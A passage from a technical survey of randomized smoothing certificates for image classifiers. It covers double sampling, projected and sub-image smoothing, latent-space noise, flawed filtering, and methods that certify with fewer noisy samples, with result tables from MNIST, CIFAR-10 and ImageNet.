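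The experiments used the restricted distribution as Q on ImageNet. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the ball model describes the networks less accurately, the same type of noise at 0.8σ worked better.

The table shows certified accuracy (%) for networks trained on noisy images. Both certificates use generalised Gaussian noise, and each entry is the highest accuracy among σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 at that radius.

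| Dataset | Certificate | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 96.9 | 88.4 | 57.6 | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| | Double sampling | 97.0 | 89.8 | 61.6 | 34.1 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 41.3 | 18.9 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| | Double sampling | 42.7 | 20.6 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 47.0 | 33.2 | 21.4 | 13.7 | 7.8 |
| | Double sampling | 48.4 | 35.3 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 |

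Double sampling helps at every radius shown, and helps most at the larger ones. On ImageNet, it also did better than the gradient certificate of Mohapatra and colleagues, with less than a tenth as many noisy copies.

The measured gains are much smaller than the asymptotic claim suggests. At σ = 1.00, double sampling raised the average certified radius by 5.1% on MNIST, 4.9% on CIFAR-10 and 10.8% on ImageNet. The larger gain on ImageNet is in the direction the theory predicts, but the average radius on ImageNet was 0.750, only 1.6 times the CIFAR-10 average of 0.469. Growth with √d would make it seven times as large. Most of the difference between the two datasets is already present with the ordinary certificate, which gives a ratio of 1.5. At the same σ, the theorem would guarantee a radius of 7.8 for every ImageNet image that met its conditions, but double sampling certified 5.7% of the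 images at radius 3.0.

Training explains part of the shortfall. Li and colleagues found much larger gains on the ImageNet network of Salman and colleagues, where 200,000 to 800,000 copies gave radii about twice the ordinary ones. That network was trained on ordinary Gaussian noise, and its correct answers were more concentrated around each image. Training on generalised noise raised certified accuracy under the ordinary certificate but made the boundary of the ball less sharp, so double sampling added less. Li and colleagues suggest training networks specifically to preserve concentration.

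Part of the gain also only offsets the loss from changing the noise. With the same kind of network on ImageNet, double sampling with generalised noise fell slightly short of Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, and reached less than half their certified accuracy at 3.0. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary noise with strong training and the ordinary certificate does as well as their method or slightly better. They trained their ImageNet networks on the new noise for only ten further epochs, so longer training might narrow the gap.

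## Does smoothing in fewer dimensions help?

Dipole smoothing and double sampling keep the noise in all d dimensions and are meant to get more information from it. Blum and colleagues suggested reducing the number of dimensions before adding noise, for example with principal component analysis.

Photographs compress well because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) reports that 620 of the 3,072 principal components of CIFAR-10 account for 99% of the variance. If a classifier needs only these components, it does not need to respond to noise or attacks in the others.

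### Project, certify and carry the region back

Choose r perpendicular directions in the space of images, with r smaller than d, and let Px be the list of an image's r coordinates along them. Certification then has four steps:

1. Replace the image x with the r numbers Px.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number, turn the result back into an image, classify it and count the votes.
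3. Apply the ordinary formula. No change to the r numbers with a Euclidean norm below R = σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer.
4. Carry this region back to the original image. A perturbation δ changes the r numbers by Pδ, so the answer is safe from every δ with ‖Pδ‖₂ < R.

Any perturbation has a part along the retained directions and a part perpendicular to them. The projection removes the perpendicular part, however large, and leaves the retained part unchanged. If R = 1, for example, the certificate covers a perturbation of length 5 whose retained part has length 0.9, but not one of length 1.1 that lies entirely in the retained directions. An attacker who knows the projection can confine the perturbation to those directions, so the certified Euclidean radius is still R.

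In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) observe that adding noise within the subspace is equivalent to adding ordinary noise to all d values and then projecting. This is because P(x + ε) = Px + Pε, and Pε is Gaussian noise in r dimensions with the same σ. The method is therefore ordinary smoothing with a base classifier that first projects its input.

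An ordinary network could learn to apply the same projection, so projecting cannot improve on the best possible classifier at a given σ, and it may remove useful detail. If projecting increases the Euclidean radius in practice, this is because trained networks are not good enough at ignoring noise in directions they do not need. The certified region does grow, however, because the classifier ignores the discarded directions and the certificate can account for this.

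### Heavier noise in a subspace

Awasthi and colleagues argue that σ can grow by about √(d/r) when the noise is confined to r dimensions. If the values of an image have a typical size of 1, its Euclidean norm is √d. Noise in all d dimensions has a norm of about σ√d, which equals the image's norm at σ = 1. Noise in r dimensions has a norm of only about σ√r, so σ can reach √(d/r) before the noise has the same norm as the image.

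Averaging an image from 224 down to 32 pixels per side projects it onto 3,072 dimensions. This gives √(d/r) = 7, the same factor as in Cohen and colleagues' resolution argument.

The total length of the noise is only a rough guide to the damage it does. Raising σ by a factor of √(d/r) strengthens the noise in every retained direction. Most of an image's length comes from a few strong components, and stronger noise can hide weaker ones that a classifier needs.

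Awasthi and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but not on ImageNet. They kept 200 principal components in each colour channel, or 600 of 3,072 values. They multiplied the baseline σ by λ√(d/r) and varied λ. Values of λ near 0.5 worked best, giving much larger radii with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. If r counts all 600 values, √(d/r) is 2.26, so setting λ to 0.5 adds only about 13% more noise than the baseline.

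Both the projected network and the baseline used the adversarial training of Salman and colleagues. Among CIFAR-10 networks with at least 35% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, the baseline labelled about 50% of unperturbed images correctly and the projected network about 65%. The baseline was better at very small radii because the projection loses some detail.

The maximum-norm radius is usually the Euclidean radius divided by √d. With a projection that keeps r values, the divisor is instead the largest Euclidean length that a change of at most 1 per value can have after the projection. This divisor is always between √r and √d. With 600 retained values on CIFAR-10, it could be as low as 24.5 instead of 55.4.

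Ordinary principal component analysis is unlikely to come close to the lower limit. Overall brightness is one of the main ways photographs differ, so the retained directions will usually include something close to it. If they include it exactly, the projection does not shorten a uniform change in brightness, and the divisor is still √d. The brightness detector remains the worst case, and the per-pixel radius can then grow only if the network stays accurate at a larger σ.

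Awasthi and colleagues therefore looked for projections with a small divisor, and measured the size of attacks in the image's frequency components (its discrete cosine transform) instead of its pixels. There, overall brightness is a single number, and keeping r of the components gives a divisor of exactly √r. But a guarantee against limited changes to each frequency component differs from one against limited changes to each pixel.

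### A much larger volume with a similar radius

Pfrommer and colleagues study the certified region, which is a cylinder with a ball of radius R in the r retained directions and no limit in the other d − r. Its volume is infinite, so they measure only the part inside the cube of valid images, which has sides of length 1.

They prove that this part has a volume of at least

V_r × Rʳ × (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−r),

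where V_r is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. The number t is the smallest possible maximum-norm distance from the image to uniform mid-grey, if one may change only its discarded components.

The factor V_r × Rʳ is the volume of the ball in the retained directions. The remaining factor is a lower bound on the volume of the slice of the cube that runs along the discarded directions. Vaaler proved in 1979 that a flat slice through the centre of a unit cube has a volume of at least 1, however it is tilted. If the slice misses the centre by t, a cube of side 1 − 2t centred on the slice's nearest point to the centre still fits inside the unit cube, so the slice's volume is at least (1 − 2t)^(d−r). Moving within the ball can increase the distance from the centre by at most R, which gives the term −2R.

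The volume of an ordinary certified ball is V_d × Rᵈ, and V_d is extremely small for large d. For CIFAR-10, V_d is about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁵. The cylinder avoids most of this loss in volume because it is round in only r dimensions.

The table gives the median volumes for correctly classified images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with the same dimension as CIFAR-10 images. The last column gives the radius of a ball with the same volume.

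| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Median volume | Radius of an equal ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Projected, r = 450 | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 1.24 |
| SVHN | Ordinary smoothing | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ | 0.54 |
| SVHN | Projected, r = 150 | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ | 4.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain of 1,202 orders of magnitude in volume is equivalent to multiplying the radius of a ball by about 2.5, because the ball's volume grows with the 3,072nd power of its radius. Even this overstates the protection against an attacker who can choose the direction of the perturbation. Pfrommer and colleagues report that the radii in the projected space are similar to those of ordinary smoothing.

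The volume is more informative about typical perturbations than about the worst one. A perturbation in a random direction has about √(r/d) of its length in the retained directions. At r = 450 on CIFAR-10 this fraction is 38%, so the certificate covers most random perturbations of length up to about 2.6R.

The volume bound also barely reflects how robust the classifier is. Increasing R enlarges the ball but shrinks the slice, and the bound is largest at R = r(1 − 2t)/(2d), which is at most 0.073 for r = 450. Pfrommer and colleagues use this radius whenever the certified one exceeds it, so a classifier certified at 0.5 gets the same bound as one certified at 0.1.

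A classifier can still be vulnerable to changes in the discarded directions. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network using only the components beyond the first 620. When allowed to change each value by roughly four times as much, these attacks succeeded about as often as unrestricted ones. Random changes of the same size were much less effective. Projection removes this weakness completely, but the classifier must still respond to real differences between images in the remaining directions.

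They did not test on ImageNet. Checking whether the certificate covers a given perturbation is easy at any image size, since it only requires calculating ‖Pδ‖₂. But finding t means solving an optimisation problem with d − r variables, which took about 16 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and would not fit in their computer's memory for ImageNet. They expect a much larger gain in volume on ImageNet. That gain would follow from the geometry of high-dimensional balls and would not imply a larger radius.

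### Two sub-images

Xia and colleagues use both halves of the image separately instead of discarding one. They split each two-by-two block of pixels into its two diagonal pairs and give one pair to each sub-image. The sub-images have m and n values, with m + n = d, and here both are d/2. Each sub-image gets its own noise and base classifier, and the smoothed classifier returns the class whose two probabilities have the largest sum.

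Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the winning class for the two sub-images. An attacker splits a perturbation into parts of length a and b, one for each sub-image. The certificates combine as follows:

1. By the ordinary half-space argument, the attacked probabilities are at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − a/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) − b/σ).
2. The answer cannot change while their sum is above 1, because every other class then has a sum below 1.
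3. Since 1 − Φ(z) = Φ(−z), the sum of the two lower bounds is above 1 exactly when a + b < σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The right-hand side is R₁ + R₂, the sum of the ordinary radii for the two sub-images.
4. The sub-images share no pixels, so the whole perturbation has length √(a² + b²). For a given sum a + b, this is smallest when a = b, where it equals (a + b)/√2.

The certified radius is therefore

R = (R₁ + R₂)/√2.

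If both probabilities equal p, this radius is √2 × σΦ⁻¹(p), or 41% more than the ordinary radius. At p = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.60 instead of 0.42. An attacker who changes only one sub-image must overcome both classifiers' margins in that sub-image, and one who changes both must divide the perturbation between them.

Ordinary smoothing could produce the same smoothed classifier from a base classifier that uses one half of the pixels, chosen by a coin toss. The ordinary certificate would then give a radius of only σΦ⁻¹(p). The extra factor of √2 comes from measuring the two probabilities separately and knowing which pixels affect each one.

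Xia and colleagues describe the benefit as a limit on the radius that falls as 1/√m + 1/√n instead of 1/√d. They apply the bound of Wu and colleagues to each sub-image, which gives R₁ < (5/√m) × Ψ₁ and R₂ < (5/√n) × Ψ₂. Here Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ are the radii of balls that contain slightly more than p₁ and p₂ of the noise in each sub-image. Adding the bounds and dividing by √2 gives

R < 5Ψ₁/√(2m) + 5Ψ₂/√(2n).

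With equal halves, 1/√m + 1/√n = 2√2/√d, so the expression still falls as 1/√d if Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ stay fixed. But with Gaussian noise, Ψ₁ is about σ√m and Ψ₂ about σ√n, so the dimensions cancel, as they do for whole images. The method therefore raises the limit only by a constant factor, from 5σ to 5√2σ at any image size.

The table shows certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each entry is the better result from two noise levels, with 100,000 noisy copies.

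| Dataset and training | Method | σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | Ordinary | 0.25, 0.50 | 76.2 | 42.4 | 22.2 | 9.9 | 0 |
| | Sub-images | 0.18, 0.36 | 83.4 | 50.2 | 24.7 | 10.5 | 0 |
| | Sub-images | 0.25, 0.50 | 78.1 | 48.7 | 24.5 | 12.9 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet, noise | Ordinary | 0.25, 0.50 | 67.0 | 48.4 | 38.0 | 28.4 | 0 |
| | Sub-images | 0.18, 0.36 | 70.6 | 52.0 | 38.4 | 25.4 | 0 |
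| | Sub-images | 0.25, 0.50 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 35.6 | 29.8 | 21.0 |
| ImageNet, consistency | Ordinary | 0.25, 0.50 | 64.8 | 54.0 | 42.2 | 35.0 | 0 |
| | Sub-images | 0.18, 0.36 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 35.2 | 0 |
| | Sub-images | 0.25, 0.50 | 64.8 | 44.6 | 39.6 | 36.6 | 29.0 |

Noise levels of 0.18 and 0.36 are lower than the ordinary ones by a factor of √2, so the sub-image method gives the same radius as ordinary smoothing at the same p. It usually does better at these levels, because each classifier's input has less noise and half of the pixels are enough to classify most images. The gain is not clearly larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, it is 7.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on ImageNet with noise training, and 2.0 and 4.4 with consistency training.

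The jump from 0 to 21.0% at radius 2.0 comes mainly from the sampling ceiling, which at σ = 0.50 is 1.91 for ordinary smoothing but about 2.7 for the sub-image method. Ordinary smoothing with σ = 1.00 had already reached 19% at radius 2.0.

At the same σ of 0.25 with noise training, the average certified radius rose from 0.43 to 0.56 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.48 to 0.62 on ImageNet. Both gains are about 30%, somewhat less than the 41% that equal p would give, because a classifier that receives only half of the pixels usually has a lower p.

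Xia and colleagues report some of their largest gains with a diffusion denoiser, but their proof does not cover those results. They recombine the two noisy sub-images before denoising, so a change to one sub-image can affect both classifiers. They argue that a perturbation aimed at the classifier has little influence on the denoiser, which is plausible but not guaranteed. If both classifiers depend on the whole image, the same derivation gives a radius of only (R₁ + R₂)/2, without the factor of √2.

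### Noise inside the network

A network can also compress an image nonlinearly. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) splits a network into an encoder and a classifier and adds noise to the encoder's output, called the latent representation. The ordinary formula then gives a radius R_z for changes to that representation.

An attacker changes the image, however, so the certificate also needs to know how much the encoder can magnify a change. If the encoder e satisfies

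‖e(x) − e(x′)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂

for all images, the certified radius in the original image is R_z/L. The number L is the encoder's Lipschitz constant. (The printed theorem places this condition on the classifier, but the proof correctly uses the encoder.)

For ordinary networks, the known upper bounds on L are usually too large to be useful. Zeng and colleagues therefore keep L to at most 1 by building the encoder from orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of any change, and activation functions that do not increase it. A larger L would not help, since the encoder could magnify the image and the attack by the same factor.

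Their main aim was speed. The encoder runs once per image, and only the remaining layers process each noisy copy.

| Dataset | σ | Accuracy, ordinary / latent | Average radius, ordinary / latent | Seconds per image, ordinary / latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 80.8% / 77.6% | 0.47 / 0.44 | 11.2 / 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 49.4% / 50.7% | 0.53 / 0.52 | 13.0 / 8.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 73.9% / 69.7% | 0.65 / 0.53 | 99.8 / 47.9 |
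| ImageNet | 1.00 | 69.2% / 65.1% | 2.12 / 1.85 | 87.9 / 46.9 |

On ImageNet, latent smoothing takes roughly half the computing time of ordinary smoothing but reduces the average radius by 19% at σ = 0.25, 9% at σ = 0.50 and 13% at σ = 1.00. The table is useful only for comparing the two methods, because its ImageNet figures for ordinary smoothing are much higher than in other studies. Cohen and colleagues, for instance, measured 44% accuracy at σ = 1.00.

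A deeper encoder saves more time but restricts more of the network. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, making 13 of 18 layers orthogonal instead of 9 reduced the time to 6.1 seconds, but accuracy fell to 71.3% and the average radius to 0.39.

The latent representation can be larger than the image. On CIFAR-10 it had at least 32,768 values, more than ten times as many as the input, yet the radii were close to those from ordinary smoothing. The certificate depends on σ, p and L, not on the number of latent values. But an encoder that preserves the length of every change removes no attacks, so it does not extend the certified region as a projection does.

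### When the guarantee holds

A fixed projection keeps the Gaussian guarantee because it treats every noisy copy the same way, whichever image the copy came from, so it can be part of the base classifier. The guarantee also holds if the projection depends on the noisy copy. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, Goli and Farnia (2024) divide each noisy image into regions of similar colour, called superpixels, and replace every pixel with its region's average. With 1,000 regions of about 50 pixels each on ImageNet, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of about seven.

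Goli and Farnia found that smoothing in fewer dimensions gave higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing at the same σ on CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes. They used standard pre-trained networks, so the advantage may be smaller for networks trained to handle noise. Using too few regions removes detail that the classifier needs.

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, choose the noise based on the original image x. They take its 500 nearest neighbours and add noise only in the directions in which those neighbours vary, with more noise where they vary more. They do not project the image, so the classifier can still respond to changes in the remaining directions, which receive no noise. The certificate therefore covers only an ellipsoid within the chosen subspace. A perturbation with even a small part outside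 that subspace has no guarantee.

The guarantee also assumes that the noise chosen for x stays the same when the image changes, so it does not cover a system that finds new neighbours for each image.

With σ = 0.50, the method correctly certified whether a person was smiling in 92% of 100 test photographs of faces from CelebA, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The two percentages are for different kinds of protection, because σ multiplies the local variation between images in this method and pixel values in ordinary smoothing. Niazi and colleagues also tested an ImageNet classifier, but they added noise to a list of concepts extracted from each image, so that result, 63.8% against 0% at σ = 0.50, does not give a radius for changes to pixels.

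Another way to stay close to natural images is to discard noisy copies that look wrong and count votes among the rest. Unlike a projection, this can break the guarantee. Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with noise of σ = 1. The base classifier returns class 0 for negative numbers and class 1 for positive ones. A filter keeps a noisy copy only if the classifier is more than 90% confident, which here means the number is below −1 or above 1.

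At the point −0.1, the noisy input falls below −1 with probability Φ(−0.9) ≈ 0.184 and above 1 with probability Φ(−1.1) ≈ 0.136. Class 0 therefore receives 0.184/(0.184 + 0.136), or about 57.6%, of the retained votes. Putting this share into the ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the vote is tied at 0 by symmetry, and class 1 wins at 0.01, which is only 0.11 away and so inside the claimed radius.

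The correct calculation uses the shares of all the copies drawn, including the discarded ones. The longer formula then gives

(1/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1,

which is the exact distance to the change of class.

The retained vote cannot guarantee any positive radius without further information about the filter. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any share between 1/2 and 1, there is a filter for which the answer changes arbitrarily close to the image. The ordinary formula still holds if the retained set is fixed and convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The cube of valid pixel values is convex, unlike the two separate tails in the counterexample.

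They also tested a released CIFAR-10 system that discards copies with confidence below 90%. Among 128 images chosen without looking at the model's answers, they confirmed 12 cases in which the filtered classifier changed its answer inside the claimed radius. Under the invalid formula, the system appears to certify 60.1% of the test images correctly at radius 0.5. A valid calculation for the same filtered classifier gives 32.0%, less than the 39.2% that ordinary smoothing certifies without a filter.

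## Can an image be certified with far fewer samples?

The standard procedure classifies 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of every image. Some methods use fewer copies and still guarantee that each image's certificate is wrong with probability at most α. Others predict the result instead of sampling it, so their guarantee holds only on average over many images or for an approximation of the network.

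### How much radius a small sample loses

*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* reports that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly reduces the radius by about 20% at the same α. The table shows how the loss depends on p when α = 0.001 and the count equals its expected value.

| True p | 100,000 copies | 10,000 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
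| 0.60 | 0.24σ | 0.21σ | 0.13σ |
| 0.80 | 0.83σ | 0.80σ | 0.70σ |
| 0.99 | 2.29σ | 2.21σ | 1.98σ |
| Every copy agrees | 3.81σ | 3.20σ | 2.46σ |

The paper explains the 20% with two approximations. The first replaces the Clopper–Pearson bound with a normal one,

L ≈ p − z√(p(1 − p)/n),

where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. The second is Shore's formula for the bell curve, Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 5.063 × (p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135). Together they give the radius as an explicit function of p and n, so an analyst can predict how much more copies would add.

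If p is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1 across images, the normal bound implies a loss of about 2z/√n as a fraction of the average radius. This is 2% with 100,000 copies, 6% with 10,000 and 20% with 1,000. With 100 copies, the exact bound gives a loss of about half.

The approximation fails when p is close to 1 because its margin of error shrinks toward zero. For p = 0.999 and 1,000 copies, it predicts a radius of 2.64σ, while the exact bound gives 2.36σ. Even a unanimous vote among 1,000 copies certifies only 2.46σ. The certificates remain valid because they use the exact bound, but the approximation overestimates the radius for many ImageNet images. When votes are unanimous, going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 reduces the radius by 35%.

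Using fewer noisy copies of each image barely affects certified accuracy at small radii. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network at σ = 0.50 with 2,000 copies per image, and certified 47.6% of images correctly at radius 0.5. Cohen and colleagues had measured 46% with 100,000 copies, on fewer images. At radius 1.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 29%, but 2,000 copies can't certify any image beyond radius 1.35.

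Using fewer samples matters even more for models that generate text, because the model must generate a complete answer for each noisy copy. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to models that answer questions about images. Noise is added only to the image, and a second model, the oracle, sorts the answers into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless". The paper derives the same saving in samples without assuming that p is evenly spread.

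The oracle can make mistakes. Suppose it labels a share ε of harmful answers as harmless and the same share of harmless answers as harmful. If q is the share of all answers it labels harmless, the true harmless share is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Seferis and colleagues conclude that q is a lower bound on the true share whenever q is above 1/2 and ε is below 1/2. This requires the two error rates to be equal. If the oracle labels a fifth of the harmful answers as harmless but never makes the opposite mistake, q = 0.80 means a true share of only 0.75. The ordinary certificate for the model and oracle combined needs no such assumption, but it guarantees only that the oracle's label stays the same.

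### A separate budget for each image

Giving every image the same number of copies is wasteful, because some radii stop growing long before others. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, choose n for each image so that the expected loss of radius stays below a set limit, such as 0.05:

1. Classify a pilot batch of 1% of the full budget, and compute a range that is likely to contain p.
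2. For each end of the range, look up the smallest n that keeps the radius within 0.05 of what the full budget would give. The table depends only on p, so one table serves every image and takes less than a second to compute.
3. Use the larger of the two values of n.

The results below are for 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1.00. Losses are relative to the full budget, and the average radius counts wrong predictions as zero.

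| Full budget | Method | Average copies | Minutes | Average radius | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Same n for all | 26,000 | 250 | 0.917 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | n chosen per image | 25,987 | 250 | 0.958 | 0.05 |
| 500,000 | Same n for all | 83,000 | 797 | 0.967 | 0.43 |
| 500,000 | n chosen per image | 82,899 | 796 | 1.005 | 0.10 |

The per-image budget was nearly four times as fast as using all 100,000 copies for every image, which took 962 minutes. Images with p close to 1 receive the most copies, because extra copies still increase their certified radii. At radius 3.5, the per-image budget certified 13.4% of images, while a fixed 26,000 copies certified none, because that many copies can certify a radius of at most 3.46. At radius 1.0, the per-image budget certified slightly fewer images than the fixed budget, 31.8% against 32.6%.

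The published algorithm includes the pilot copies in the final count, even though it has already used them to choose n. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that n does not depend on the votes being counted, so the true failure probability can exceed α. Leaving out the pilot copies and drawing all n copies afresh fixes this flaw. At a full budget of 100,000, the fix requires 1,000 extra copies per image, or about 4% of the average used here.

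Lin and colleagues measured a much smaller saving from this method in their own ImageNet tests, 110 seconds per image compared with 124. The saving depends on the permitted loss and on how the values of p are distributed.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A user who only needs to know whether an image is safe at one chosen radius can stop sampling once the votes are clear enough to decide. An ordinary confidence bound does not allow such early stopping, because each check of the count adds another chance of error. Voráček uses confidence sequences, series of bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − α, however long the sampling continues.

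One way to build such a sequence is to divide α among the planned checks. Another is to use betting. Suppose the chosen radius requires p to exceed p₀. The procedure starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes some of it on the winning class before each copy, at odds that would be fair if p were exactly p₀. If p is p₀ or less, the money cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.001, the test can therefore conclude that p exceeds p₀ as soon as the money reaches 1,000 units. A second account that bets against the winning class can stop the test when the image is clearly not certifiable.

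At a radius of 0.5σ, p₀ is 0.691. If the true p is 0.80, a bettor using the best possible stakes reaches 1,000 units after about 230 copies on average, while a fixed plan needs about 600 for comparable reliability. If p is 0.70, the bettor needs about 40,000 copies and the fixed plan about 110,000. The best stake depends on the unknown p, so a practical method must learn it from the votes and needs somewhat more copies.

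The table shows the average number of copies that Voráček needed on CIFAR-10, compared with an earlier adaptive method.

| Radius | Earlier adaptive method | Dividing α | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

Voráček proved that the number of copies grows at the best possible rate, so a better stopping rule could reduce it by little more than a constant factor. On ImageNet, Lin and colleagues measured 24.9 seconds per image with betting and 123.5 seconds with 100,000 copies. Certified accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point at every radius tested.

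The saving is smaller when the user wants each image's full radius. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues tested an early-stopping method based on this work, and it still used an average of 7,281 of 10,000 copies.

### Tighter bounds from the same copies

Voráček's randomised version of the Clopper–Pearson bound raises the radius only slightly, typically from 3.81σ to 3.84σ when all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, and from 2.46σ to 2.50σ when all of 1,000 do.

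The potential gain is larger when the votes are spread over many classes and the certificate must also bound the runner-up's probability q. In that case, the grouping method of Delattre and colleagues helps by dividing α among a few groups of classes instead of all 1,000 classes. The two leading classes stay separate, and all other classes form one group. If that group has more votes than the runner-up, the algorithm removes classes from the group until its total no longer exceeds the runner-up's.

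Suppose the winner has 45% of the votes from 1,000 noisy copies, the runner-up 20%, a third class 15% and all the others together 20%. Dividing α = 0.001 among 1,000 classes gives a radius of about 0.15σ, while dividing it among these four groups gives 0.21σ. Nearly doubling the number of copies would give about the same gain. With 100,000 copies, both methods give about 0.34σ.

Dividing α into two parts is enough if a separate pilot batch picks the candidate class, although Delattre and colleagues argue that earlier work, including Voráček's, was wrong to use only two. Half of α covers the lower bound on the candidate. The other half covers the upper bound on the runner-up, which is the largest of the upper bounds computed for each remaining class at α/2. The bound for the true runner-up, or for any one class tied for it, fails with probability at most α/2. The largest bound is at least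 as high, so it fails no more often, and the certificate does not need all 1,000 bounds to hold at once. In the example, this gives about 0.22σ without grouping.

Delattre and colleagues also derive a larger radius for networks with a Lipschitz bound. Smoothing alone limits the slope of p to 0.40/σ, or 0.80 per unit of distance at σ = 0.5. If the network's own scores can change by at most 0.40 per unit, a smoothed average of 0.8 stays above 0.5 within a distance of 0.75, compared with the ordinary radius of 0.42. This larger radius applies to averages of continuous scores, which need different confidence bounds from votes. It also requires a proven limit on the network's slope, and computing the exact limit is intractable for large networks.

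### Predicting the vote with a second network

All of these methods still sample every image from scratch. RRISE, which Park and colleagues introduced in June 2026, trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote from the clean image:

1. Classify 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and record the share of votes for each class.
2. Copy the base classifier and retrain its final part to predict these shares.
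3. On held-out images, measure how much the surrogate overstates the winning probability, and subtract a safety margin from all later predictions.

The third step uses conformal calibration, which turns past errors into a guarantee about new ones. Let q be the probability that the surrogate gives to its chosen class. Take M held-out images from the same distribution as future images. For each one, sample noisy copies and compute a lower bound on the true probability of that class, with failure probability β. Subtracting this bound from q gives the overstatement. Sort the M overstatements and let the margin δ be the one in position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up. Park and colleagues prove that for a new image

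P(p ≥ q − δ) ≥ 1 − β − γ.

The proof works because a new image's overstatement is equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 overstatements. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). If q − δ exceeds 1/2, the surrogate's class also matches the smoothed classifier's with the same probability.

Certification then requires one pass through the surrogate. The table shows the share of images that each method classified correctly with a positive radius. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing.

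| Dataset | 10,000 copies | RRISE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% | 0.84 |
| TinyImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% | 0.55 |

These results allow a failure probability of 25% instead of the usual 0.1%. This makes little difference for ordinary smoothing, since the number of copies grows only with ln(1/α). It can make a large difference for RRISE, because δ has to cover only about three quarters of the overstatements at 25%, but nearly the worst error among a thousand or more held-out images at 0.1%. The same δ applies to every image, so it also limits the radius. With δ = 0.05, no image can get a radius of more than 1.64σ.

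Preparing the surrogate takes about as much computation as certifying every training image once. RRISE therefore breaks even with ordinary smoothing after about as many queries as there are training images, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for TinyImageNet. It breaks even with adaptive sampling after about 200,000 queries. Park and colleagues did not test full-size ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images. Labelling those images using 10,000 noisy copies of each would take about 3,900 processor-hours at the speed of Cohen and colleagues' 2019 experiments.

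The guarantee can also leave the deployed system open to attack. It covers the smoothed classifier, which gives the same answer throughout a ball around x, but the system returns the surrogate's answer. If an attacker changes x to x′ inside the ball, the surrogate may be fooled even though the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, because the surrogate is an ordinary network. The calibration does not cover x′ either, because an attacked image does not come from the distribution of the held-out images.

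### Approving images with a limited error rate

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi and colleagues, November 2026) includes the attack in its guarantee. Its method, ProxC, replaces the certificate with a test on one noisy copy, approving an image if the network's score for its class is above a threshold. The paper guarantees that, on average, an attack will both change the prediction and pass the test for at most a share α of future images. Here α is 5%, which is a rate over images, not a failure probability for each one.

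To choose the threshold, they run the ordinary certificate on 200 to 500 held-out images. Only images without a certificate can be false approvals. An attack of size r can raise the chance of approval, so the rate of false approvals on unattacked images must stay below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

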